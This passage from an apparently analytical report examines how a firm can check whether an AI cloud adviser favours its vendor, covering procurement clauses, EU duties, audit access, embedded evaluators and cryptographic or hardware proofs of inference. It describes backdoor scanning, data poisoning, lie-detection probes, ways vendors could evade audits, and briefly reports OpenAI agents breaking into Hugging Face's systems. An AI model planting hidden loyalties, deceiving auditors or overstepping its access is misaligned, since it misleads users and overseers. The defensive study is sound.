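The final clause treats replacing a model differently from changing one that stays in service. Before a contractor discontinues or replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to let the government use the successor alongside the old one. This overlap must last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava points out that "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee. If another company controls the retirement date, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available.

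Thirty days is enough for the kind of test the cloud adviser needs. The firm could put the same storage questions to both versions and the control models in an afternoon, then spend the remaining weeks checking the classifications and retesting anything suspicious. The test would be much harder once the old version was gone, because the firm could compare the new model only with stored answers.

For other changes, the contractor must notify the government within seven days of identifying a material change that increases bias in the outputs, weakens guardrails or degrades performance or truthfulness. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects. Zava notes that the seven days begin when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice is not advance warning.

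That starting point is a serious weakness when the concern is favouritism. Suppose an update raises the share of recommendations that go to the vendor's own storage from 30% to 40%. If the vendor tests for political bias but never for commercial bias, it may not identify the increase, and then the seven days would never start. To prove a breach, the buyer would have to show that the recommendations changed and that the contractor knew. The buyer can show the change with its own tests, but it would need the contractor's records or staff to prove knowledge. A better clause would require notice of the change itself, whether or not the vendor thinks it matters.

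The right to run tests is stronger. The government may run automated tests of how safe, truthful and unbiased the model is, check whether it volunteers ideological content, and assess "other factors determined by the Government". The last phrase is broad enough to include commercial favouritism. According to Zava, the tests can cover the system as the contractor has deployed and configured it for government users. An agency can therefore test the prompts, filters and search tools its staff use, rather than rely on results from a separate demonstration. The March draft would have obliged contractors to provide the tools for automated testing, but under the final text they must only use best efforts to do so.

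An agency's options after a bad result are less certain. It can stop using the model at any time, which protects users from further harm but doesn't compensate anyone. To terminate for cause, it would have to show that the contractor had broken the clause, for example by failing to make reasonable efforts towards objectivity. Evidence that a model favours its vendor's storage by 10 points does little to show how hard the vendor tried to avoid it. If the agency did succeed, the clause limits the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs to 25% of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order.

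The clause also requires contractors to provide, through a documented API, a summary of the system's intermediate actions, including which model it chose to handle a request and which sources it retrieved. This would help an agency find out whether a default search source had pushed its users towards one supplier. But the duty covers only steps that the system performs and records, and the clause states that the summary is not a faithful account of the model's internal reasoning. The summary might show that the model read a vendor's brochure, but not how much the brochure affected the recommendation.

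### Information duties in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the cloud-adviser firm would normally count as a downstream provider, because it builds its own AI system on another company's general-purpose model. Article 53 requires the model's provider to give such firms documentation that lets them understand what the model can and cannot do. The documentation includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, how to integrate it and, where applicable, the type and origin of its training data.

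This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers that signed the transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to answer downstream firms' requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days.

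The list of required contents doesn't mention commercial interests. A deployer could argue that a known bias towards the provider's own services is a limitation it needs to understand, and it could easily request that information in writing. But the Act protects trade secrets and confidential business information, and it doesn't require every provider to test for such bias. A deployer that gets an evasive reply can complain to the authorities, though it would have no measured bias to cite unless it had run its own test.

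Public buyers in the EU can also use model contractual clauses for AI, last updated in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. They are voluntary and mainly cover subjects from the AI Act, such as documentation, transparency, human oversight and auditing. They leave liability, payment and intellectual property to the rest of the contract. A buyer worried about favouritism would have to add its own definition of favouritism and a remedy for it.

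### Terms a deployer could ask for

Some terms that would reassure the cloud-adviser firm are almost impossible to enforce, because the vendor holds all the evidence of a breach. The table lists eight terms that a deployer might request.

| Term | What would break it | Could the deployer prove a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor lists its own products, investors, partners and paying sponsors that could gain from the model's advice | It leaves one out | Sometimes, from company filings or news reports |
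| The vendor adds no instruction, filter or default source that favours anyone on the list | It adds one | Rarely from outside |
| The vendor does not train the model to favour anyone on the list | It does so | Hardly ever, because a tilt doesn't show intent |
| The model's tilt stays below an agreed limit on an agreed test | The tilt exceeds the limit | Yes, with a large enough test |
| The vendor gives 30 days' notice before changing the model, or the text and tools around it | It makes a change without notice | Partly; repeated probes detect many changes but can miss added instructions |
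| The old and new models are both available for 30 days | The vendor withdraws the old one early | Yes |
| The deployer may test without warning, and its account gets no special treatment | The vendor blocks tests or treats them differently | Blocking, yes; special treatment, rarely |
| The vendor keeps the full text it added to each request and shows it to an independent auditor on demand | It doesn't produce the record | Yes |

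The fourth term would give the firm the most protection against ordinary favouritism, because it applies regardless of why the model is biased or what the vendor knew. When drafting it, the parties have to agree on the kind of question, the counting rule and the control models. Changing the controls could turn a breach into a pass, but they could avoid arguing about controls by using a swap test.

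The limit also has to allow for chance. Suppose the contract sets it at 5 points and counts a breach only when the whole 95% interval lies above that. If the vendor's model picks the vendor's storage in 40% of answers and the controls do so in 30%, the firm needs about 700 independent answers from each side for the interval to lie above the limit. With that sample, the test would miss a true tilt of 10 points about half the time. To catch it four times in five, the firm would need roughly 1,400 answers from each side. That test would still cost little, but a vendor would be right to reject a clause that let the firm repeat it every week until it found a breach by chance. One scheduled test each quarter, with a confirmatory test on new questions, would be fairer.

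Vendors are likely to object to questions they can't see, as BSA did when GSA proposed undisclosed government tests. The objection is reasonable if the vendor could lose a contract over the result, but a vendor that sees the exact questions beforehand can adjust its model to pass them. The parties could agree on the method and some sample questions in advance, have a third party write the actual test questions, and give those to the vendor after the test so it can challenge the scoring.

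The firm could adapt GSA's June wording for the second and third terms, replacing "partisan or ideological judgments" with a preference for the vendor or any company on the list. The vendor would promise not to embed such a preference through training data selection, fine-tuning, retrieved references, system prompts or other configuration. The firm could probably never prove a breach by testing, but the promise could still be useful if a whistleblower or court case produced evidence of one. A vendor's refusal to sign would also be informative, although a cautious legal department might refuse for innocent reasons.

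The last term partly solves this problem. The firm can't prove that the vendor inserted a harmful instruction, but it can easily prove that the vendor failed to hand over a record it had agreed to keep. The firm could choose 200 past requests, including some in which the adviser recommended the vendor unusually often, and ask an auditor to read everything the model received. A dishonest vendor could falsify the records, but that would be deliberate fraud, probably involving several employees, and riskier than quietly adding a sentence to a prompt. The record would not reveal a preference in the model's weights.

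The contract should set remedies that apply without a calculation of the damage, because nobody can say exactly which customers would have chosen differently. The firm could ask for the right to leave without penalty, recover prepaid fees and receive a fixed sum for each confirmed breach. It should also follow Vought's advice to agencies and have the contract state that the neutrality terms are material, so that the vendor can't dismiss a breach as a technicality.

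A small firm may get none of this. GSA had much more bargaining power and still got only "reasonable efforts" in several places. Before signing, the firm can ask the vendor in writing whether it adds text to API requests and whether any of that text mentions products or suppliers. It can also ask whether the vendor has tested if the model favours the vendor's own services, and what it found. In many legal systems, a knowingly false answer that persuades a customer to sign can count as misrepresentation, even if the contract contains no promise of neutrality. If the vendor won't answer, the firm can put the same questions to a competing vendor.

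## Access beyond the API for independent auditors

If a vendor tells the cloud-adviser firm in writing that it adds nothing about suppliers to API requests, the firm has only the vendor's word. An independent auditor could check by reading any instructions the vendor inserts, searching the training data or examining the model. Few vendors would give that access to every small customer, but a vendor might give it to one auditor whose findings all its customers could read.

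### The dispute over black-box access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor who can only send prompts has little basis for predicting how the model will answer others. The auditor can't test the system's parts separately, so a filter could hide a fault in the model behind it. When a test reveals a fault, the outputs rarely show where it came from. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a suspected behaviour, and can retrain a copy to bring out behaviour that the vendor's training suppressed. Documents and staff interviews help the auditor decide what to look for. That may matter most for the cloud adviser, because an auditor who finds a training plan that mentions defence contractors no longer has to guess the activation condition.

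Others treat black-box access as a minimum that can still yield useful evidence, and the experiments so far give each side some support. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites the game in which four teams looked for a model's hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found it, and the team limited to an API did not. Only one team was limited in this way, though, and it may have had other weaknesses. The paper also cites a study of deception in which methods that look inside a model did only slightly better than methods that don't.

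A vendor can provide deeper access without handing over its weights. In an approach called structured access, the vendor builds a controlled interface through which approved people run certain analyses on its servers. Toby Shevlane proposed this in 2022, and Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager developed it for outside researchers in 2023. Charnock and colleagues explain that it can include some grey-box and white-box tools. At present, according to Vadlamani and colleagues, trusted outside auditors typically get grey-box access and regulators get grey-box or white-box access, while academic researchers and civil-society groups get only black-box access.

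Even access to token probabilities alone would let an auditor test for favouritism with fewer questions. Suppose the adviser's model recommends the vendor's storage 30% of the time on average, and this probability varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points. An auditor who could read the probability directly would need about 170 questions to match the precision of 400 questions answered once each, because the randomness of individual answers would no longer add error. This works only if the product's name appears at a predictable place in the answer, and it works poorly for models that reason at length before answering.

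### Three simulated audits

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much access helps an auditor compared with two other resources, data (the number of queries or transcripts) and computing power. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job and varied all three resources. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's output. Higher levels added the raw score or word probabilities behind the output, then the activations of the model's hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output. The team measured computing power by the size of the probe and ran each combination of resources 64 times.

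The results differed considerably between the three tasks they chose.

| Simulated audit | Models audited | Effect of more data | Effect of more access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Large | Small |
| Detecting manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Useful up to about 100 queries per model | Decisive |
| Detecting lies | Four open language models | Large without hidden layers, modest with them | Large for one hidden layer, then very small |

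In the fairness audit, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. It was given between 4 and 100 of the classifier's answers. With a fairly large probe, more answers reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of answers. Access to the hidden layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs.

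Measuring ordinary favouritism is similar, since the cloud-adviser firm also subtracts one rate from another, though its two rates come from different models. The similarity suggests that someone measuring a broad tilt towards the vendor's storage would gain more from asking another few thousand questions than from seeing the model's activations.

In the manipulation audit, a dishonest developer answered one query with the model's answer to another, chosen so that the prediction changed but still looked plausible. The team scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, however much data and computing power it had. Adding the raw score raised the average by 0.08, adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, the middle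 layer added almost nothing, and the first hidden layer added 0.05. With all of this access, the probe averaged roughly 0.69, so it was still a poor detector.

This method would not detect a vendor that ran the auditor's questions on a separate, impartial model, because the probe would find no mismatch between the questions and the activations. Access to a model's internals is useful only if the auditor knows that customers get the same model.

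The lie-detection audit tested a probe on language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive, and the probe had to identify the lies. Access to one hidden layer raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With one hidden layer, the probe scored 0.98 using 3,000 transcripts and 0.92 using only 100. Without access to any hidden layers, it scored 0.90 using 3,000 transcripts.

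These probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For lies in which a model deliberately picked a different answer from its usual one, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More training data usually made the results on new kinds of lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probe learned details specific to the lies it was trained on. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty would have the same difficulty, because they would have no labelled examples of it to train a probe on.

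The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation audits took only five inputs and learned from synthetic data, so their exact results are weak evidence about commercial language models. Many of the comparisons also use the best of the 64 runs, which a real auditor could not identify. But a better method might achieve more with the same resources. None of the simulated auditors could read training data or documents, which may be the most useful material for investigating commercial bias.

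Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and vendors could sometimes trade one resource for another. A vendor that refuses to reveal activations might instead offer a very large number of free queries. An auditor testing for ordinary favouritism should probably accept.

### Training data and weight scans

Training records are the best place to look for the cause of a tilt. An auditor could count how often each storage service appears in the vendor's training text, much as Waight and colleagues searched an open dataset for Chinese state media. The auditor could then read the examples and ratings from later training, along with the instructions given to the people who wrote them. If the text contains ten times as many of the vendor's manuals as a rival's and the ratings look normal, the tilt is probably accidental. An instruction for raters to prefer the vendor's products would be strong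 evidence of intent, which output tests cannot provide.

A data search can also miss poisoned documents. Anthropic's poisoning experiment needed only 250, which would be easy to overlook among many millions. The auditor also has to trust that the vendor has handed over everything. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that even white-box access is insufficient if the vendor could have altered the material. They grade evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have tampered with it unnoticed, and ordinary logs that the provider controls get a 1.

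A scan of the weights can look for a planted trigger without relying on the vendor's documents. In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner for backdoors in open language models, based on three signs:

- When the trigger appears, a backdoored model focuses on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less random.
- The model tends to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Sending it the special markers that normally frame a chat can make it repeat fragments of them, including the trigger.
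- Partial or garbled versions of the trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact wording.

The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, then picks out suspicious fragments, scores them for these signs and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. Auditors can use it without knowing what the backdoor does. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, both clean and with planted backdoors, and reports a low rate of false alarms.

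The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and Microsoft says that varied responses are harder to trace. An adviser that praised the vendor's storage in different words to each customer would be one of the harder cases. The trigger might also be an ordinary company name, which could be harder to single out because it appears in thousands of innocent documents. The scanner needs the model's files, so only the vendor of a closed model, or an auditor the vendor trusts with the weights, could run it. A clean scan would make a crude backdoor less likely but provide only weak evidence against a subtle loyalty.

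### How much an auditor takes on trust

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which express how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's honesty.

| Level | What the auditor assumes about the vendor | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the vendor | The peak of current practice |
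| AAL-2 | Relies less on the vendor's statements, sees more non-public information and examines the company more broadly | A near-term goal for leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the vendor | Not yet feasible |

At AAL-1, an auditor who asks for the instructions that the vendor adds to API requests might have to accept whatever the vendor supplies. Only at AAL-4 could the auditor rule out that the vendor had prepared a clean set for the audit. An audit at today's levels therefore can't rule out a secret loyalty that the vendor's management planted. It is more likely to detect one planted by a lone insider, because management would then want the auditor to succeed.

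Several of the paper's authors work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that assess AI companies and would benefit from more auditing. This is a reason for some caution about the recommendation that every frontier developer should have audits, though it doesn't undermine the distinction between the levels.

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels by what evaluators can see. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, AL2 grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 white-box access with comprehensive information. They designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities and matched them to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice. The levels don't measure how far evaluators can trust what they see, so an auditor with AL3 access could still provide little assurance if the vendor had edited the records.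 Evaluators may also lack the time to use their access. Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Evaluators inside the vendors

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The six METR employees have workspace and equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Outsiders who work this way are called embedded evaluators. In a 2025 review, METR had depended on non-public evidence from existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff. Embedded evaluators don't have to wait for the company to select and hand over material, though the company still decides which systems they can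 reach.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can require redactions, and it soon did so in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

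Access to the private evidence still changed what the public learned. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

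A vendor could describe a commercial tilt in the same way, truthfully reporting an estimate of 4.9 points as "below 5 points." A deployer would want an auditor who was free to report the exact figure.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

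OpenAI's earlier practice shows how much the terms of access can limit an investigation. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

### The fight over publication

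Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence." But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the private negotiations who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were also discussing whether their own staff should watch embedded teams at work, and whether to bar an evaluator from working at two companies at once.

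The companies have secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters learn things that would help an attacker. Token probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. An evaluator who works for several vendors might unintentionally pass on know-how. Anthropic says that information about its computing power and training is commercially sensitive, and that some safety information could help malicious users.

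Evaluators can reduce these risks but not eliminate them. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Even so, METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole an API key for public models and later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues also suggest measures used in other industries, such as on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts and records of every file an evaluator opens.

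A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information a lab considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. There would be less overlap in an audit of commercial bias, so the case for secrecy is weaker. Competitors would learn almost nothing from a finding that none of the inserted instructions named a storage supplier, or from a measured tilt of 3 points. The mix of documents in the training data is more sensitive, but an auditor could report whether it favoured the vendor without publishing the proportions.

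Critics also doubt that these evaluators are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should help with staffing but doesn't change who controls its access. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale gives an auditor the top grade for independence only if it has enforceable rights of access and someone other than the audited company appoints and pays it.

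A voluntary arrangement gives an auditor no such rights. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the institute had previously worked with the company.

### Whether anyone audits for favouritism

None of the published mandates clearly includes a test of whether a model favours its vendor's products. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of long-horizon autonomy, scheming, deception and subversion of oversight, planning of laboratory work, and offensive hacking. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. METR's November work at Anthropic concerned the automation of AI research. A model could pass all of these assessments and still recommend its vendor's storage too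 often.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover intentional misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. An accidental bias that costs users money might count as unintended behaviour, but a deliberate bias introduced by the vendor doesn't fit any of the four categories well. Auditors would also check companies' safety and security claims, so a vendor could bring favouritism within an audit's scope by making a claim about it. Anthropic already instructs Claude, in the model's constitution, not to favour the company in its advice, and an auditor could test whether training achieves this.

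A secret loyalty is more likely to fall within an existing mandate. In the September essay that Gyges quotes, Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators should help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. An evaluator who examined how Anthropic trains its models might come across data meant to make a model loyal to a particular party, even without looking for it.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. These audits probably won't measure commercial bias. California's comparable law, SB 53, requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which Goyal and colleagues describe as narrowly defined around death, injury and catastrophic risk. If Illinois auditors define safety as narrowly, a skewed storage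 recommendation will be outside the scope of their audits.

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, is a more relevant precedent for the cloud adviser. It requires bias audits of automated tools that employers use to choose staff, which shows that legislators can require auditors to measure a specific bias. Favouritism may be easier to audit than the risks evaluators focus on today. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of loss-of-control risk lags behind the talk of auditing it, with no settled methods and companies rarely making claims that anyone could cleanly verify. Auditors can check a claim about how often a model recommends its vendor's storage if they use control models and ask enough questions.

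### What a deployer could use in a published report

An auditor could publish several findings that the cloud-adviser firm has no way to obtain for itself, or could obtain only less precisely.

| Possible finding | Access the auditor would need | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| No text that the vendor added to API requests in October named a supplier | Server records of complete inputs | Altered records, and preferences in the weights |
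| The vendor's later training data and instructions to raters did not favour its products | Training data, documents and staff | Withheld data, and preferences learned from web text |
| Over 20,000 questions, the model recommended the vendor's storage 1 to 3 points more often than the controls did | API access with a large query allowance | Rare conditions and later versions |
| A weight scan found no likely trigger | The model's weights | Triggers with varied effects |

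The firm should first check that the report covers the model version it uses, as served through the API. An audit of the vendor's chat product, or of a model before its final round of training, may not apply. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. A finding about instructions the vendor inserts could lapse the next day if the vendor rewrote them, while a finding about training data would hold until the next model.

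Ghanem and Al-Bander add that a genuine, unaltered record can still be incomplete. They want auditors to state which population each record came from, what they excluded and why. For example, if an auditor read the inserted text for 10,000 requests, the firm needs to know whether the requests were a random sample of API traffic or whether the vendor selected them. If the vendor had excluded defence customers, the finding would not cover the case that worries the firm.

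A redacted report can still be useful, but the firm should give less weight to any conclusion that depends on redacted evidence. METR's disclosures at least let readers identify those conclusions. If an auditor doesn't disclose whether the vendor removed anything, the firm can't tell which conclusions to discount.

Until someone publishes such a report, deployers can request that their vendor ask an evaluator who already has inside access to check for commercial favouritism too. This would add fairly little work, since the evaluator would need to search the inserted instructions and training guidelines for a short list of company names, then run a large swap test. A single small customer has little influence, but a trade association or a public buyer could make the request on behalf of hundreds of deployers and pay for the work.

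## Cryptographic and hardware proof of what was run

An auditor's report helps the cloud-adviser firm only if the model the auditor examined also answers the firm's customers. Statistical identity tests give some evidence of that, but they can miss added instructions or an occasional switch to another model. A vendor could instead attach evidence to each reply without revealing the weights, using either a mathematical proof or a statement signed by the hardware that ran the model.

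### A public fingerprint of the model

The vendor first runs the model's weights through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code, and publishes that code as a commitment. Nobody can feasibly find different weights that produce the same code. The vendor can therefore keep its model private but can't later pass off another model as the one it committed to.

Anyone with a copy of an open model can recompute the commitment described in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). Nobody outside the vendor can do this for a closed model, so deployers can learn little from the commitment until an auditor with deeper access links it to a model the auditor has tested.

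A commitment also covers only what the vendor puts into it. If it covers the weights alone, the vendor can still add a sentence about storage to every request. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a broader commitment that includes hidden prompts, the templates that insert text, and the rule for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. Outsiders couldn't read the hidden prompt, but they could check that it was the one the vendor had committed to.

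### Proving that a reply came from the committed model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. Here the statement is roughly "the committed weights produced this reply to this prompt". The vendor's software writes the model's arithmetic as equations, commits to the intermediate values, and answers random challenges about them. If any step were wrong, the answers would almost certainly fail the check.

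Until recently, cryptographic proofs of what was run were far too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for a single run of a model with 7 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, built with academic and industry collaborators. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026). FlashProve needs about nine seconds on one Nvidia H100 chip.

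| System | Model tested | Time to prove | Proof size | Does it hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (about 17 billion used per token) | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 seconds | 8 MiB | By design, but part of the security argument is unfinished |

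The times come from different hardware and cover different amounts of checking, so they don't rank the systems.

Proving a reply still takes much more computation than generating it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, so the firm would probably check replies after customers had received them. Sable's overhead is 41 to 50 times, or 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reveal the weights, so Sable as built suits open models.

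FlashProve and Sable also don't prove that the ordinary version of a model was run. Because rounding on a GPU can differ between identical requests, both systems replace the model with a version that uses exact integer arithmetic. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picked the same most likely token as the original at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. This figure doesn't measure how much product recommendations would differ, so an auditor should test the integer version for favouritism if customers will get it.

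### Proofs that could miss a changed product name

A vendor has to replace a large part of the computation to cut costs, but may need to change only a supplier's name to sell storage. Some systems for proving what was run aren't designed to catch such a small change.

FlashProve's default setting checks a single token, according to Solberg, whose system competes with it. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. FlashProve also accepts a reply that the vendor has cut short. If the model recommended the vendor's storage and then mentioned a cheaper rival, the vendor could cut the mention of the rival and still supply a valid proof. Sable checks every token, the random choices between tokens, and the rule for stopping.

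FlashProve-Next lets the vendor serve its ordinary model and checks random samples of the computation afterwards. Its default guarantee applies only if operations that make up at least half of the compute, or at least half of the generated tokens, break the rules. If a 300-token answer names a supplier five times, at three tokens each, replacing every mention changes only 5% of the tokens. Song explicitly excludes such small changes. Lowering the threshold to 10% would not cover this case either, and proving would take about 6.6 times as much work.

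The firm also has to trust more than the mathematics. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to verify the security of FlashProve's protocol. But the team doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, and nobody has formally verified the software that generates the proofs.

### Hardware that signs what it ran

Secure hardware requires much less computation. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor, designed so that the machine's operator can't read or alter what happens inside. The hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The firm can compare this signed statement, called an attestation, with the software it expects.

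*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a current version of this for AI, in which an Intel processor and the Nvidia chips each provide an attestation and the hardware encrypts the traffic between them. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the encrypted connection adds under 7% overhead for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion.

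The firm needs to know what the measurement includes. If the vendor loads the weights or its own instructions after launch, the attested software has to hash them too, or the signature won't cover them.

A deployer relying on hardware attestation also has to trust the manufacturer and the secrecy of the signing keys. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that places a device between the processor and its memory. The attack can expose attestation keys, which SecurityWeek reports attackers could use to run AI workloads without the protections while appearing to have them. The attacker needs physical access and, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), control of the operating system's core. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced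 no plans for a fix because physical attacks are outside the product's scope, and Intel (2025) took the same position on scope.

An outside criminal would struggle to meet those conditions, but whoever runs the data centre already meets them. This is a serious weakness because the firm wants evidence against its own vendor. The attestation is more convincing if an unrelated company runs the servers and neither that company nor the chip maker gains from the adviser's recommendations.

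### Audits inside secure hardware

An auditor can use the same hardware to test a model without seeing its weights. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which the vendor loads an encrypted model and the auditor loads encrypted test questions. A sealed environment runs the test, then publishes the result with hashes of the model and the test. When a customer later uses the model, another sealed environment checks that the model's hash matches the published one and signs a statement linking the model, the audit result, the prompt and the reply.

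This would settle one dispute over contract terms. The vendor would never see the questions, so it couldn't adjust its model to them, and the auditor couldn't copy the model. But the audit software outputs only a single overall result, which is enough for a swap test but not for an auditor looking for a hidden loyalty, who needs to read the suspicious conversations.

The prototype ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second at $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that suitable GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times. Users of the prototype also have to trust Amazon, which would be a problem when auditing an AI adviser suspected of favouring Amazon's storage. The team suggests running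 the audit on several makers' hardware, though a security failure in any one system could then leak the model or the questions.

### The cloud adviser with a proof on every reply

Suppose the cloud adviser's vendor calls its model M and adopts a full scheme with zero-knowledge proofs that cover every token:

1. The vendor publishes a commitment to M's weights, the instructions it adds and its rule for choosing tokens.
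2. An auditor reads those instructions and tests M for favouritism. Every test reply comes with a proof, so the vendor can't give the auditor a different model. The auditor finds a tilt of 1 to 3 points towards the vendor's storage and publishes this next to the commitment.
3. The firm sends a customer's question with a fresh random number, which stops the vendor from reusing an old reply.
4. The vendor returns an answer and a proof. The firm checks the proof against the commitment in the auditor's report.

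| Concern | What valid proofs would settle |
|---|---|
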